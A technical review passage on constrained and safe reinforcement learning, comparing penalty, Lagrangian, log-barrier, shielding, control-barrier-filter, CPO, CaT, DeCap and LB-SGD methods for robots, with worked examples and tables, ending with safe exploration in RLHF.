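In a study by Lee, Schroth and colleagues, IPO had the highest reward of the constrained methods and slightly more violations than most. The spread in violations was about as large as the averages, so the ranking of the leading methods is unreliable. The team chose normalised P3O for their real robot because it needed the least tuning. The published version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), evaluates the five algorithms on three robot models.

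### Why the results disagree

The penalty weight a method needs depends on whether the cost advantages are normalised. In the ANYmal study, P3O needed a weight of 120 to bring violations below one per episode, and finding that weight took five attempts. After Lee, Schroth and colleagues divided the cost advantages by their standard deviation, a weight of 1 worked on the first attempt.

The difference can be so large because dividing a cost by its standard deviation amplifies rare violations. If a cost is 1 on a share p of steps and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is about √p when p is small. Dividing by it multiplies the cost signal by about 10 when violations occur on 1% of steps, and by about 100 when they occur on 0.01%. A fixed weight then becomes stricter as violations get rarer, which gives P3O some of the adaptability of a multiplier. The choice of weight may also explain why P3O's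 results differ so much between studies. Its policy ended right at the limits on Raibo, but OmniSafe's *Case Study* describes P3O as relatively conservative, with lower costs and lower rewards.

Huang and colleagues gave P3O a weight of 1 on both energy, measured in joules, and a symmetry error with a limit of 0.05. There is no reason to expect equal weights to suit such different quantities. They acknowledge this and suggest normalising the costs for larger sets of constraints. A true log barrier on expected cost does not depend on the cost's unit, but its weight still depends on the scale of the reward.

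The limits also differed. Kim, Oh and colleagues moved each limit to just above the current cost, so their barrier always had positive slack. It is less clear what happened to IPO on the humanoid. A true logarithm cannot settle outside the limit at any weight, so the policy that missed 60 joules must have trained with some other rule for violations. The formula in the paper doesn't settle the matter, because it takes the logarithm of the cost minus the limit, which exists only when the policy is already over. (The sign in the printed multiplier update is reversed too, so both are probably misprints.)

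On ANYmal, the desired limit was zero violations. That leaves IPO no positive slack, so Lee, Schroth and colleagues had to tune the limit as well as the barrier. Tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.05 lowered the reward from 24.7 to 22.2 without reducing violations, so they judged IPO too sensitive.

A limit of zero also causes problems for a multiplier, because the cost can never be below the limit and so the multiplier can rise but never fall. In the first two PPO-Lagrangian settings on ANYmal, the reward collapsed to less than 2, and a different starting value for the multiplier brought it back to 25. With the humanoid's limit of 60 joules, the multiplier could rise or fall, and learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 all led to about the same energy use. This difference in limits is the most likely reason the two studies differ on how much tuning PPO-Lagrangian needs.

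Teams put more tuning effort into the method they are developing. Kim, Oh and colleagues had adapted IPO to their robots before they compared it with P3O. Huang and colleagues tried only two energy weights for IPO. One was too weak, and the other, ten times larger, made the policy too cautious. A weight between them might have done as well as PPO-Lagrangian. The ANYmal study treated its algorithms most equally, and there the barrier, the multiplier and the linear penalty finished close together. Still, having to search for a good setting is a disadvantage for a designer who can do only one or two training runs. On this evidence, normalised P3O is the safer first attempt when the limit is zero, and PPO-Lagrangian is safer when the limit is a budget the policy can stay below.

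## What do hard constraints guarantee that a barrier does not?

Hard enforcement checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that could violate the constraint. A log barrier only changes which policies the training objective favors, so it doesn't block any action. A single update can still jump over the limit, and because the slack is an estimate, a policy can look feasible when it isn't. A return-level barrier also limits only an average, so individual episodes can still violate the constraint. Hard enforcement avoids these problems, but it requires predicting what each action could lead to.

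### Checking an action before it happens

Checking that the next state is safe is not enough, because an action can lead to a safe state and still make a later violation unavoidable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it gets there. Suppose the car chooses a new acceleration every half second, between −5 and 5 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 40 metres to stop. If the cliff is 45 metres away and the car holds its speed for one more step, it will still be on the road but only 35 metres from the cliff, which is too close to stop.

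Under the general rule given by Krasowski and colleagues, an action counts as verified only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one verified action available. A system that starts in a state with a verified action, and takes only verified actions, therefore stays safe until the episode ends. The check may reject some safe actions but must never approve an unsafe one.

A hard constraint's guarantee covers every step, including the first steps of training, and no amount of reward can override it. The guarantee depends on a model that can be much simpler than the full environment but must include everything relevant to safety, with bounds on disturbances and measurement errors. Designers often weaken the guarantee to exclude accidents that other people or vehicles make unavoidable.

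Methods differ in what they do when an action fails the check. Suppose the car is 60 metres from the cliff, travelling at 20 m/s, and the policy proposes an acceleration of 5 m/s², which is outside the verified range of −5 to 4.47 m/s².

| Method | What the car does | What the method must know |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Chooses only from −5 to 4.47 in the first place | The whole verified range |
| Replacement with a fallback | Brakes at 5 | Whether the proposed action is safe, and one safe alternative |
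| Random replacement | Picks any value from −5 to 4.47 | The whole verified range |
| Projection | Accelerates at 4.47 | The verified range, in a form an optimiser can search |

### Masks and shields

When there are only a few actions, a mask sets the probability of each unverified one to zero and rescales the rest. If the car can only accelerate at 5, hold its speed or brake at 5, and the policy gives these probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mask rules out accelerating and raises the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. A learner that estimates the value of each action must also apply the mask to actions in the next state, or its estimates will include rewards from actions it can never take.

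Continuous actions are harder to mask. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the policy's output to fit the verified range, but their method works only if that range has the same centre as the full range. At 60 metres this leaves a range of −4.47 to 4.47, so the car can't brake at full strength. At 45 metres the verified range is −5 to −2.42, and no range centred on zero fits inside it.

A shield is software that enforces rules of this kind, including rules about sequences of events. In one example from Alshiekh and colleagues, whenever a valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then builds the shield by treating safety as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves, and finding every state from which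 the learner can still avoid breaking the rule. While the learner runs, the shield either gives it a list of safe actions or corrects any unsafe action it chooses.

The shield works with almost any learning algorithm, because its guarantee does not depend on how the learner chooses actions. But the simplified model must include everything the real environment might do. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the time to build this kind of shield grows exponentially with the number of states, which restricts it to small problems.

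A simpler shield hands control to a fallback controller whenever an action fails the check. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the system then never breaks its constraints if it starts in a state the fallback can handle. But most such shields intervene only when the policy is about to do something unsafe, and a correction that late can be a poor way to complete the task.

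### Replacing or projecting an action

Projection replaces each unsafe action the policy proposes with the closest safe one. Every proposal above 4.47 therefore becomes exactly 4.47, so the learner explores the edge of the safe range far more than the middle. Random replacement spreads this exploration over the whole range.

Krasowski and colleagues compared masks, replacement and projection on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated four-rotor drone. All three kept the system safe. Replacement is simple to build and performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the safety check intervened improved training further, so a soft penalty helped even when a hard constraint already prevented every violation.

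The learning algorithm also needs a rule for which action to record after a correction. PPO and similar methods learn from actions drawn from their current policy, so recording the corrected action can bias their updates. Methods that learn from stored experience can use the corrected action with less risk of this bias.

Some projection methods plan several steps ahead, searching for a sequence of actions that keeps the system safe and ends in a region where a known controller can hold it indefinitely. If the search fails at some step, the system continues with the previous step's plan, which still leads to that region.

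### Control barrier function filters

The reward-shaping method of Nilaksh and colleagues pays the learner for ḣ + a h, where h is a control barrier function, positive only inside the safe region, and a is a positive constant. A filter instead allows only actions that keep this sum at zero or above. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form of the problem that the filter solves at each moment:

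minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over all available actions u,

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −a h(x)

Here x is the state, f(x) is how the state would change without any action, and B(x) is the effect of the action. The left-hand side of the constraint is ḣ, the rate at which h changes. Because the constraint is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. (Krasowski and colleagues print the condition without the minus sign, which would force the system to keep moving away from the limit.)

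For the vehicle with a speed limit of 1, take h = 1 − x and let u be its acceleration. Then ḣ = −u, and the condition becomes

u ≤ a(1 − x)

With a = 2 and a speed of 0.9, the vehicle may accelerate at up to 0.2. The filter reduces a proposed acceleration of 1 to 0.2 and leaves a proposed −1 unchanged. If the vehicle always accelerates as fast as permitted, the slack shrinks by the same proportion every second and never reaches zero. If a disturbance pushes the speed to 1.2, the condition requires a deceleration of at least 0.4, which brings the speed back towards the limit.

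*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) proves that a system that starts in the safe region and always meets the condition stays there. The proof is for continuous time, but a digital controller holds each action for a short interval. An acceleration of 0.2 held for 0.1 seconds raises the vehicle's speed from 0.9 to 0.92, but holding it for a full second would raise the speed to 1.1. A finite step can therefore exceed the limit here too, unless the designer allows for the length of the interval.

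### Two kinds of barrier

The shared name has a historical basis, since Ames and colleagues trace barrier functions back to optimisation. One of their two types of control barrier function even grows without bound at the limit, and their first example of it contains a logarithm:

B = −log[h / (1 + h)]

But this logarithm is used in a constraint rather than a penalty. The controller must keep the rate of change of B below b/B, where b is a positive constant. B is therefore allowed to grow quickly far from the limit, where it is small, but hardly at all near the limit, where it is large. Ames and colleagues also developed the version based directly on h, because unbounded values are awkward for a real-time controller.

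The learner weighs a log barrier against reward, so a larger reward for speed moves the vehicle closer to its limit. The filter's limit on acceleration doesn't depend on reward. The filter also keeps running after training, whereas a log barrier affects the finished policy only through what the policy has learned.

### When no action satisfies the filter

A function that describes the safe region correctly may still be unusable as a control barrier function. Suppose the car must stay at least one second from the cliff, and the designer sets h = p − v, where p is the distance to the cliff and v is the speed. At 20 m/s and 20 metres, h is zero, so the condition does not allow h to fall any further. Since p is falling by 20 metres per second, the car would have to brake at 20 m/s². Its brakes can provide only 5 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution.

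A better choice is h = p − v²/10, the distance left after stopping at full braking. With this h, braking at 5 always satisfies the condition inside the safe region. Such a function is easy to find for a car on a straight road, but Krasowski and colleagues describe finding one as difficult in general, especially with moving obstacles.

In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts between safety and actuator limits. For systems with linear dynamics and linear safety limits, they give tests that show where the quadratic program has a solution. They also identify conflicts that no choice of the filter's constants can remove.

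Ames and colleagues avoid one source of conflict by making the performance goal soft. In their cruise-control example, the car may drive below its target speed if necessary to keep a safe distance. A soft goal doesn't help when two safety constraints conflict. A relaxed log barrier would still give the learner a compromise in that case, but it would break at least one constraint.

### Policies that depend on their filter

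If a filter corrects every mistake a policy makes during training, the policy may not learn to avoid those mistakes. In *CBF-RL*, a 2025 study of training with control barrier functions, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without collisions. One version trained with a filter, another with a reward based on the barrier condition, and a third with both. The version trained with only a filter performed well while the filter was on but much worse without it. The version trained with both reached the goal even without the filter.

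If the filter will always be present, the policy's dependence on it matters less. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training a policy through a filter and deploying it with the same filter need not reduce the reward the policy can achieve. This makes sense if the filter blocks only unsafe actions, because every safe policy then remains available. A cautious filter that also rejects safe actions can still reduce the achievable reward.

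Adding a filter only after training is more likely to hurt performance. *FAITH* (2026), which learns a filter together with the policy, found that the return fell when the policy was not trained through the filter, because it never adapted to the corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it. That filter searches for the nearest action that a learned safety critic approves, and switches to a fallback policy if it finds none.

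Both systems use a trained network as the safety check, so a hard rule may enforce a mistaken judgement. Designers may also still have to choose penalty weights. In the *FAITH* experiments, cutting the maximum penalty in training to a quarter made the resulting system less safe.

### Learning the safety check

Some recent systems learn a safety check and also calculate how likely it is to fail. One is PECTS, which Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed for machines whose dynamics and safe region are both unknown at the start. The machine has a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. At each step, PECTS does the following:

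1. It samples many possible sequences of actions and predicts their results with a group of neural networks.
2. It discards any sequence in which the expected value of a learned function h falls too fast, for instance below 99% of its current value in one step.
3. It carries out the first action of the best remaining sequence.
4. It stores the result and the sensor's labels, and periodically uses them to retrain the networks and h.

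Kaypak and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of leaving the safe region within a given number of steps. An earlier theorem used only the largest possible change in h, while theirs uses the fact that large changes are rare. Suppose h can range from −1 to 1, starts at 0.9, and may lose 1% of its value per step, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added at each step. Over 100 steps, the earlier theorem limits the probability of failure to 58%, and the new one limits it to about 0.2%. Both results assume that the condition on h holds for the real machine. PECTS can check that condition only against its learned model, so errors in the model can invalidate the bound.

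Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a barrier that is low at the start and high in unsafe states. If it starts at no more than η, is at least ν in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is at most

(η + cN) / ν

With η = 0.01, ν = 1 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 2% over 100 steps and 11% over 1,000. The algorithm learns the barrier from the data it collects while exploring, and replaces actions that would break the condition.

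A CMDP can express a limit on this probability, although Majumdar and colleagues say that a limit on an additive cost cannot. If the state records whether a failure has already happened, the cost can be 1 at the first unsafe step and 0 at all others. The expected undiscounted total is then exactly the probability of failure. Training with IPO or a Lagrangian method would still not guarantee that the policy meets the limit.

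### Where CPO fits

CPO places a hard constraint on each policy update instead of each action. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced it for neural-network policies. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy, and estimate its cost and the gradients of reward and cost.
2. Find the change in parameters that raises the predicted reward most, while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. This second restriction is called a trust region.
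3. Shorten the change if estimates from the batch show that it would break either restriction.
4. If no change inside the trust region can meet the cost limit, ignore reward and move in the direction that reduces cost.

The delivery robot's policy has parameters for speed and clearance, with reward gradients of 1 and −0.2 and cost gradients of 1 and −0.5. Suppose the slack is 0.02 and the update to the two parameters can have a length of at most 0.1. CPO's best update raises speed by 0.06 and clearance by 0.08, which adds 0.044 to the expected reward and uses all the slack. By contrast, IPO with t = 20 lowered the expected reward at the same slack to move the policy away from the limit.

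CPO therefore needs no barrier weight and leaves no margin. But the slack is still an estimate, so a policy that appears to be exactly at the limit is over it about half the time.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2D) γε / (1 − γ)²

where D is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. With D = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If each step costs either 0 or 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so in this example the bound rules out nothing. It also applies to the exact solution of the update problem, while the practical algorithm replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations.

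*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each update, meaning the most by which expected cost can exceed the limit. This bound does not apply to the cost of the worst episode, which was far above the limit in Tetteh and Fleming's tests of CPO.

In the original experiments, CPO held the average cost close to its limit on simulated tasks with a point, an ant and a humanoid. It calculates a new multiplier at every update, so it can react quickly when a policy improves. Under a Lagrangian method with a stored multiplier, the cost spiked when the ant learned to run, because the multiplier was too low for the new behaviour. Achiam and colleagues also got CPO to keep to the limit better by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

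### Constraints as terminations

Constraints as Terminations, or CaT, turns a violation into a chance of losing all future reward. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, developed it for legged robots with many constraints. It needs no safety model and only a few extra lines of code. At each step, the probability of termination is

q = the largest value, over all constraints i, of pᵢ × min(1, vᵢ/Vᵢ)

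Here vᵢ is the size of the violation, which is zero inside the limit, and Vᵢ is a running average of the largest violation in recent batches. The designer chooses pᵢ, the maximum probability for that constraint. The learner multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − q. The simulated robot keeps moving, so the learner can still learn which actions lead back inside the limits.

The penalty scales with the policy's rewards. If a robot receives 1 per step at γ = 0.99, its discounted current and future rewards total 100, and a violation with q = 0.25 reduces that total by 25. Early in training, when the robot may receive only 0.1 per step, the same violation reduces the total by 2.5. The penalty also stays useful as violations become smaller, because Vᵢ shrinks with them.

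CaT is still a soft constraint, because a violation is worthwhile if it earns more reward than it loses. It also needs non-negative rewards, since losing negative future rewards would be an advantage, as it was for the robot that gained by falling. Because q depends only on the constraint with the largest termination probability, breaking a second constraint at the same step may add no penalty.

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraint terms. The table shows results on flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs.

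| Method | Reward | Time with a joint over its torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| End future reward at any violation | 0 | – |
| CaT with every pᵢ = 1 | 0 | – |
| P3O, in the team's own version | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

The strictest versions learned nothing, because an untrained robot is always breaking some constraint and ending all future reward leaves it little to learn from. The successful version set the maximum probability of ending future reward to 1 only for collisions and foot contact force. For the other constraints, the maximum rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

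On a real obstacle course, the robot succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time. When the team also wrote the commanded speed as a constraint instead of a reward, success rose to 91%, but torque violations rose to 1.7%. Most of the gain came from climbing stairs sideways, which the first version often did not attempt.

### DeCap and the bounded barrier

CaT has no effect until a violation occurs. DeCap, the September 2026 method of Panchal and colleagues, acts earlier, as u rises from 0 at a chosen threshold to 1 at the limit. To turn the log barrier −log(1 − u) into a probability, they put it through the function 1 − e^(−κx), which turns any positive number into one between 0 and 1:

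1 − e^(κ log(1 − u)) = 1 − (1 − u)^κ

DeCap multiplies this by a set maximum to get the chance of termination.

The slope of the log barrier is 1/(1 − u), which grows without bound. The compression multiplies that slope by κ(1 − u)^κ, leaving

κ(1 − u)^(κ − 1)

When κ is above 1, the compression shrinks the slope faster than the logarithm increases it, so the slope falls to zero at the limit.

| Curve | Slope at u = 0 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.9 | u = 1 |
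|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier | 1 | 2 | 10 | ∞ |
| Bounded, κ = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bounded, κ = 6 | 6 | 0.19 | 0.00006 | 0 |
| Bounded, κ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.6 | ∞ |

With κ = 2, a state at u = 0.9 gets 99% of the penalty that a state exactly at the limit gets, so the penalty gives the learner almost no incentive to stay at 0.9. A κ below 1 would cap the penalty while keeping the log barrier's increasing slope, but Panchal and colleagues tested only κ = 2, 3 and 6.

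They trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk at commanded speeds. The table gives the percentage of steps on which at least one joint exceeded its acceleration limit. The threshold is the fraction of that limit at which DeCap's penalty begins.

| Method | Upper body | Lower body | Speed error (m/s) | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic smoothness penalty | 7.90% | 5.10% | 0.28 | 39.0 |
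| IPO, in the team's own version | 0.89% | 3.22% | 0.31 | 32.0 |
| CaT | 0.31% | 0.18% | 0.29 | 34.2 |
| Tuned smoothness penalties | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.30 | 36.0 |
| DeCap, κ = 2, threshold 70% | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.30 | 35.0 |
| DeCap, κ = 3, threshold 70% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.35 | 35.0 |
| DeCap, κ = 6, threshold 70% | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.38 | 34.5 |
| DeCap, κ = 2, threshold 90% | 0.16% | 0.19% | 0.30 | 37.2 |
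| DeCap, κ = 2, threshold 50% | 3.50% | 1.13% | 0.40 | 27.5 |

A higher κ reduced violations but made the robot follow speed commands less accurately, as a tighter limit would. At κ = 6, the penalty reaches 98% of its maximum by 85% of the limit, so it acts almost like a hard limit near the threshold. Starting the penalty at 90% of the limit gave the robot more freedom and a higher return, with slightly more violations. Starting it at 50% made training collapse, probably because ordinary movements then carried a high chance of termination.

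The tuned penalties nearly matched DeCap, the best constrained method. They are ordinary reward terms that penalise changes in the robot's commands and sudden changes in how fast those commands vary. They matched DeCap's standard setting on lower-body acceleration, with a slightly higher task return. DeCap did better on the upper body and broke the lower-body limit on command changes less often, at 0.13% of steps against 0.31%. These differences are small compared with the improvement from basic to tuned penalties, which cut lower-body acceleration violations from 5.10% to 0.16%.

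The comparison with CaT is less fair for the upper body, because Panchal and colleagues trained CaT with the looser lower-body limits for every joint. IPO's result also needs careful interpretation, because IPO limits an average and can satisfy its constraint while exceeding the limit on some steps.

In tests on the real humanoid, DeCap had a larger advantage in the upper body. Over three runs, its average change in upper-body commands was 0.10 rad/s, compared with 0.25 for the tuned penalties and 0.27 for CaT. For the lower body, the three averages were almost equal, at 1.03, 1.04 and 1.10. DeCap also carried a 1.2 kg load without help, while an operator had to step in to keep the comparison policy stable. DeCap's separate, tighter upper-body limits probably explain much of its advantage, as they did in simulation.

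## Can a log barrier keep a learner safe while it is still learning?

Under most of the methods described so far, a policy may break its limits many times before it learns to stay within them. The circling vehicle averaged a speed close to its limit of 1 but reached 2.1 on every circle. Breaking a limit in a simulator does no harm, because a reset undoes any damage. HOUND, Raibo and BRUCE all learned in simulation, so only their finished policies had to be safe.

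Violations during training matter when the learner practises on real equipment or around people. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tuning a factory machine that overheating could damage. Another example is a robot that keeps learning after it moves from a simulator to a new environment. Both need safe exploration, which means every policy the learner runs satisfies the constraints.

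A log barrier alone does not keep a learner safe during training, since one large update can cross it. Usmanova and colleagues' log-barrier stochastic gradient descent (LB-SGD) also limits the length of each update.

### A step that cannot use up the slack

LB-SGD starts from a point with positive slack z and moves a distance s along the estimated gradient of the barrier objective. Let a be the rate at which the cost rises in that direction, and let M be a ceiling on how quickly this rate can change, known as the smoothness constant. The cost then rises by at most as + ½Ms², so

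new slack ≥ z − as − ½Ms²

The rule allows an update to use at most half the slack, which requires as + ½Ms² ≤ z/2. Solving this quadratic gives

s ≤ z / (a + √(a² + Mz))

Since √(a² + Mz) is at most |a| + √(Mz), LB-SGD can use a simpler and slightly more cautious cap:

s ≤ z / (2|a| + √(Mz))

Any fraction below 1 would work in place of one half. With several constraints, the smallest cap applies. Because some slack is always left, no update can reach the limit.

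A second cap stops the update from overshooting the top of the barrier objective. It divides the slope of that objective by a ceiling on its curvature nearby. With one constraint and a reward that is linear in x, the ceiling is

(1/t)(10M/z + 8a²/z²)

This does the job of the fixed 2/t limit on step size in the classical method, but LB-SGD recalculates it at every point.

Suppose the vehicle's limit applies to its energy, x², which must stay at or below 1. The slope of the cost is 2x, so M = 2. With t = 10 and a start from rest, the first three updates are:

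| Speed | Slack | Slope of cost | Slope of barrier objective | Half-slack cap | Curvature cap | Next speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.78 |

The moves keep shrinking as the vehicle approaches 0.905, its best speed under this barrier. If the limit applies to speed itself, M is zero and the first cap is half the slack. In the earlier example, with t = 100 and a speed of 0.95, a step size of 0.1 took the vehicle to 1.03, whereas LB-SGD would take it to 0.975.

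The safety proof relies on the half-slack cap and would work for any direction of movement. The barrier helps the learner keep making progress. A learner that followed only the reward could halve its slack repeatedly, until its steps were too short to make progress. The barrier pushes it away from the constraint boundary, and Usmanova and colleagues prove that the slack then stays above a fixed multiple of 1/t. Kimiaei and Kungurtsev (2025), in *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers*, likewise attribute LB-SGD's safety to its starting point, measurements, and step and sampling rules, not to the barrier alone.

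### Working from noisy measurements

A learner has to estimate both the slack z and the cost's slope a. LB-SGD therefore calculates the caps cautiously, using a lower confidence bound for z and an upper confidence bound for a.

This caution can require many trips per update. Suppose the delivery robot needs a 99% chance of staying within its limit through 1,000 updates, and each update uses estimates of the slack, the cost gradient and the reward gradient. To meet that target, each estimate may fall outside its error band only once in 300,000 times. For a cost of 0 or 1 per trip, a standard bound then gives an error band of ±0.26 with 100 trips per update. With an estimated slack of 0.25, the robot could not take any step, because the true slack might be zero. With 1,000 trips, the band narrows to ±0.08, and the robot can count on a slack of at least 0.17 from the same estimate.

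The main alternative is safe Bayesian optimisation, which fits a probabilistic model to all the measurements so far and tries only points that the model predicts to be safe. It can find the best point overall, whereas LB-SGD may stop at a local optimum, but the computation required by the Bayesian approach rises steeply with the number of parameters. On a test problem with 20 variables, LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds, while LineBO, a Bayesian method designed for many variables, took 1,038 seconds.

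### From optimisation to CMDPs

Ni and Kamgarpour apply LB-SGD to a policy's expected total discounted costs. They maximise J(π) plus (1/t) log z for each constraint, as IPO does, but use the true return instead of PPO's clipped objective. The learner estimates everything from batches of episodes cut off after a fixed number of steps, and its confidence bounds allow for the missing part. The missing part is small. For example, at γ = 0.99, with costs of at most 1 per step, everything after step 1,000 adds at most about 0.004 to the total.

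The safety proof makes three assumptions:

- **A safe start.** The designer knows a policy that satisfies every constraint with some slack to spare.
- **Smoothness.** The first and second derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities have known ceilings, from which M follows. Softmax policies meet this condition, as do Gaussian policies with clipped actions.
- **A way back.** Whenever the policy is close to one or more limits, some single change to its parameters increases all of those slacks at a rate of at least ℓ.

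The third assumption can fail when constraints conflict, such as when a robot can clear an obstacle only by exceeding its torque limit. Ni and Kamgarpour give an example in which the policy then drifts to within roughly e⁻ᵗ of the limit. At t = 20, the remaining slack is about two billionths, which is far too small to measure.

Under these assumptions, every policy the learner runs keeps all its expected costs within their limits, with high probability. If the policy class also explores enough and can represent good policies, the final policy's return is close to the best possible. This guarantee is stronger than the one from the general theory of LB-SGD, which for non-convex problems guarantees only a point where the gradient is nearly zero.

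### The price in samples

Ni and Kamgarpour's version needs a number of samples that grows as ε⁻⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within about ε of the best return. The barrier weight 1/t has to be about ε, so the slack can also shrink to about ε. Estimating each gradient then takes about ε⁻⁴ episodes, and training takes about ε⁻² updates. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about a million times as many samples.

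Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with the published rates of other policy-gradient methods, most of them Lagrangian. A simulator here must be able to start from any chosen state and action.

| Method | Samples | Promise about violations | Needs such a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | ε⁻² | At most about ε on average over training | Yes |
| PD-ANPG | ε⁻³ | At most about ε on average over training | Yes |
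| C-NPG-PDA | ε⁻⁴ | Zero on average over training | No |
| CRPO | ε⁻⁶ | At most about ε on average over training | Yes |
| RPG-PD | ε⁻¹⁴ | None by the final policy | Yes |
| LB-SGD | ε⁻⁶ | None by any policy, with high probability | No |

An average violation of zero is a weak guarantee, because a learner can meet it by exceeding the limit by 0.5 in half its updates and staying 0.5 below it in the rest. Ni and Kamgarpour's log-barrier method needs more samples than C-NPG-PDA, the closest comparison, by a factor of ε⁻², which they attribute to safe exploration. At ε = 0.1, that is a hundredfold increase.

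The number of samples actually needed may be lower, since all of these rates are upper bounds. They were also derived under different assumptions, and CRPO's is as high as LB-SGD's even though its guarantee is much weaker. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether safe exploration itself requires so many samples or whether the high rate comes from their algorithm and analysis. In their grid world, LB-SGD stayed safe without the manual step-size tuning that IPO and RPG-PD needed, and it found the best policy with fewer samples than RPG-PD.

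### Constants that nobody knows

The guarantee covers only expected cost, so unlike a per-action filter, it does not protect single steps or episodes. It also depends on M, which was 2 in the energy example. With M = 0.2, the caps would have allowed a first update from rest to a speed of 2.24, where the energy is five times its limit. With M = 200, the vehicle would have been safe, but its first move would have been 0.005 instead of 0.5.

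The true M is seldom known for a neural network. Ni and Kamgarpour's formula for it contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so a designer who follows the formula may get very short steps. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that such constants are easy to overestimate and suggest estimating them from the problem at hand. That would speed up learning, but the safety guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of the estimate.

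The sample requirements omit other large factors. Ni and Kamgarpour's full formula multiplies ε⁻⁶ by several factors, including (1 − γ) to the power −(10 + 12m) for m constraints. With one constraint and γ = 0.99, this factor is 10⁴⁴, although steep cost gradients can cancel part of it. The guaranteed minimum slack also shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. If ℓ is half the steepest possible slope, the formula of Usmanova and colleagues gives a minimum of about 0.02/t for one constraint and less than 10⁻²⁵/t for eleven, the number used on Raibo. No designer could collect batches as large as these formulas require, so any practical version has to use smaller ones, which the proof doesn't cover.

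The method can still be useful without it. Usmanova and colleagues tested LB-SGD on three simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, with five training runs each. The policy had about 588,400 parameters and learned from camera images. To start from a safe policy, they first trained each robot with a large goal area, then switched to a smaller one. After the switch, the robots trained with LB-SGD stayed within their cost limit, while an augmented Lagrangian let the cost rise sharply on all three because its multiplier had to adjust to the new task. LB-SGD's policies earned slightly less reward.

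This experiment does not test the theorem, because the learner estimated cost from a neural-network model of the environment. Usmanova and colleagues say that the resulting errors break the proof's assumptions about measurements. They slightly overstate the case when they say that the "way back" assumption holds by definition with only one constraint. A single constraint cannot conflict with another, but its gradient could still vanish near the limit.

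IPO uses the same barrier but with a fixed step size and no equivalent of the half-slack cap, so these guarantees do not apply to it. IPO has exceeded limits in benchmarks, but that is not evidence against the guarantees.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Since people read these responses during training, a harmful policy can do damage before training ends. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts LB-SGD to this setting. The method maximises expected helpfulness while keeping one or more expected harmlessness scores above their thresholds. Each constraint's slack is the expected score minus its threshold.

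The learner receives only one-bit answers, not these scores. The answers cover three kinds of question: which of two responses is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a single response meets a given harmlessness standard. The method, ZO-LBPG, converts the share of positive answers into a number. Under the model of human choice that Chen and colleagues use in their experiments, a response that exceeds its threshold by x gets a "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a 50% share means a margin of 0 and a 73% share means a margin of about 1.

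To estimate gradients, ZO-LBPG nudges the model's parameters in many random directions. For each nudge, it generates one response from the current policy and one from the nudged policy, and evaluators compare the two. Using the same random seed for both reduces noise, because the responses are identical until the policies produce different words. People also read the nudged policies' responses, so those policies have to be safe too.

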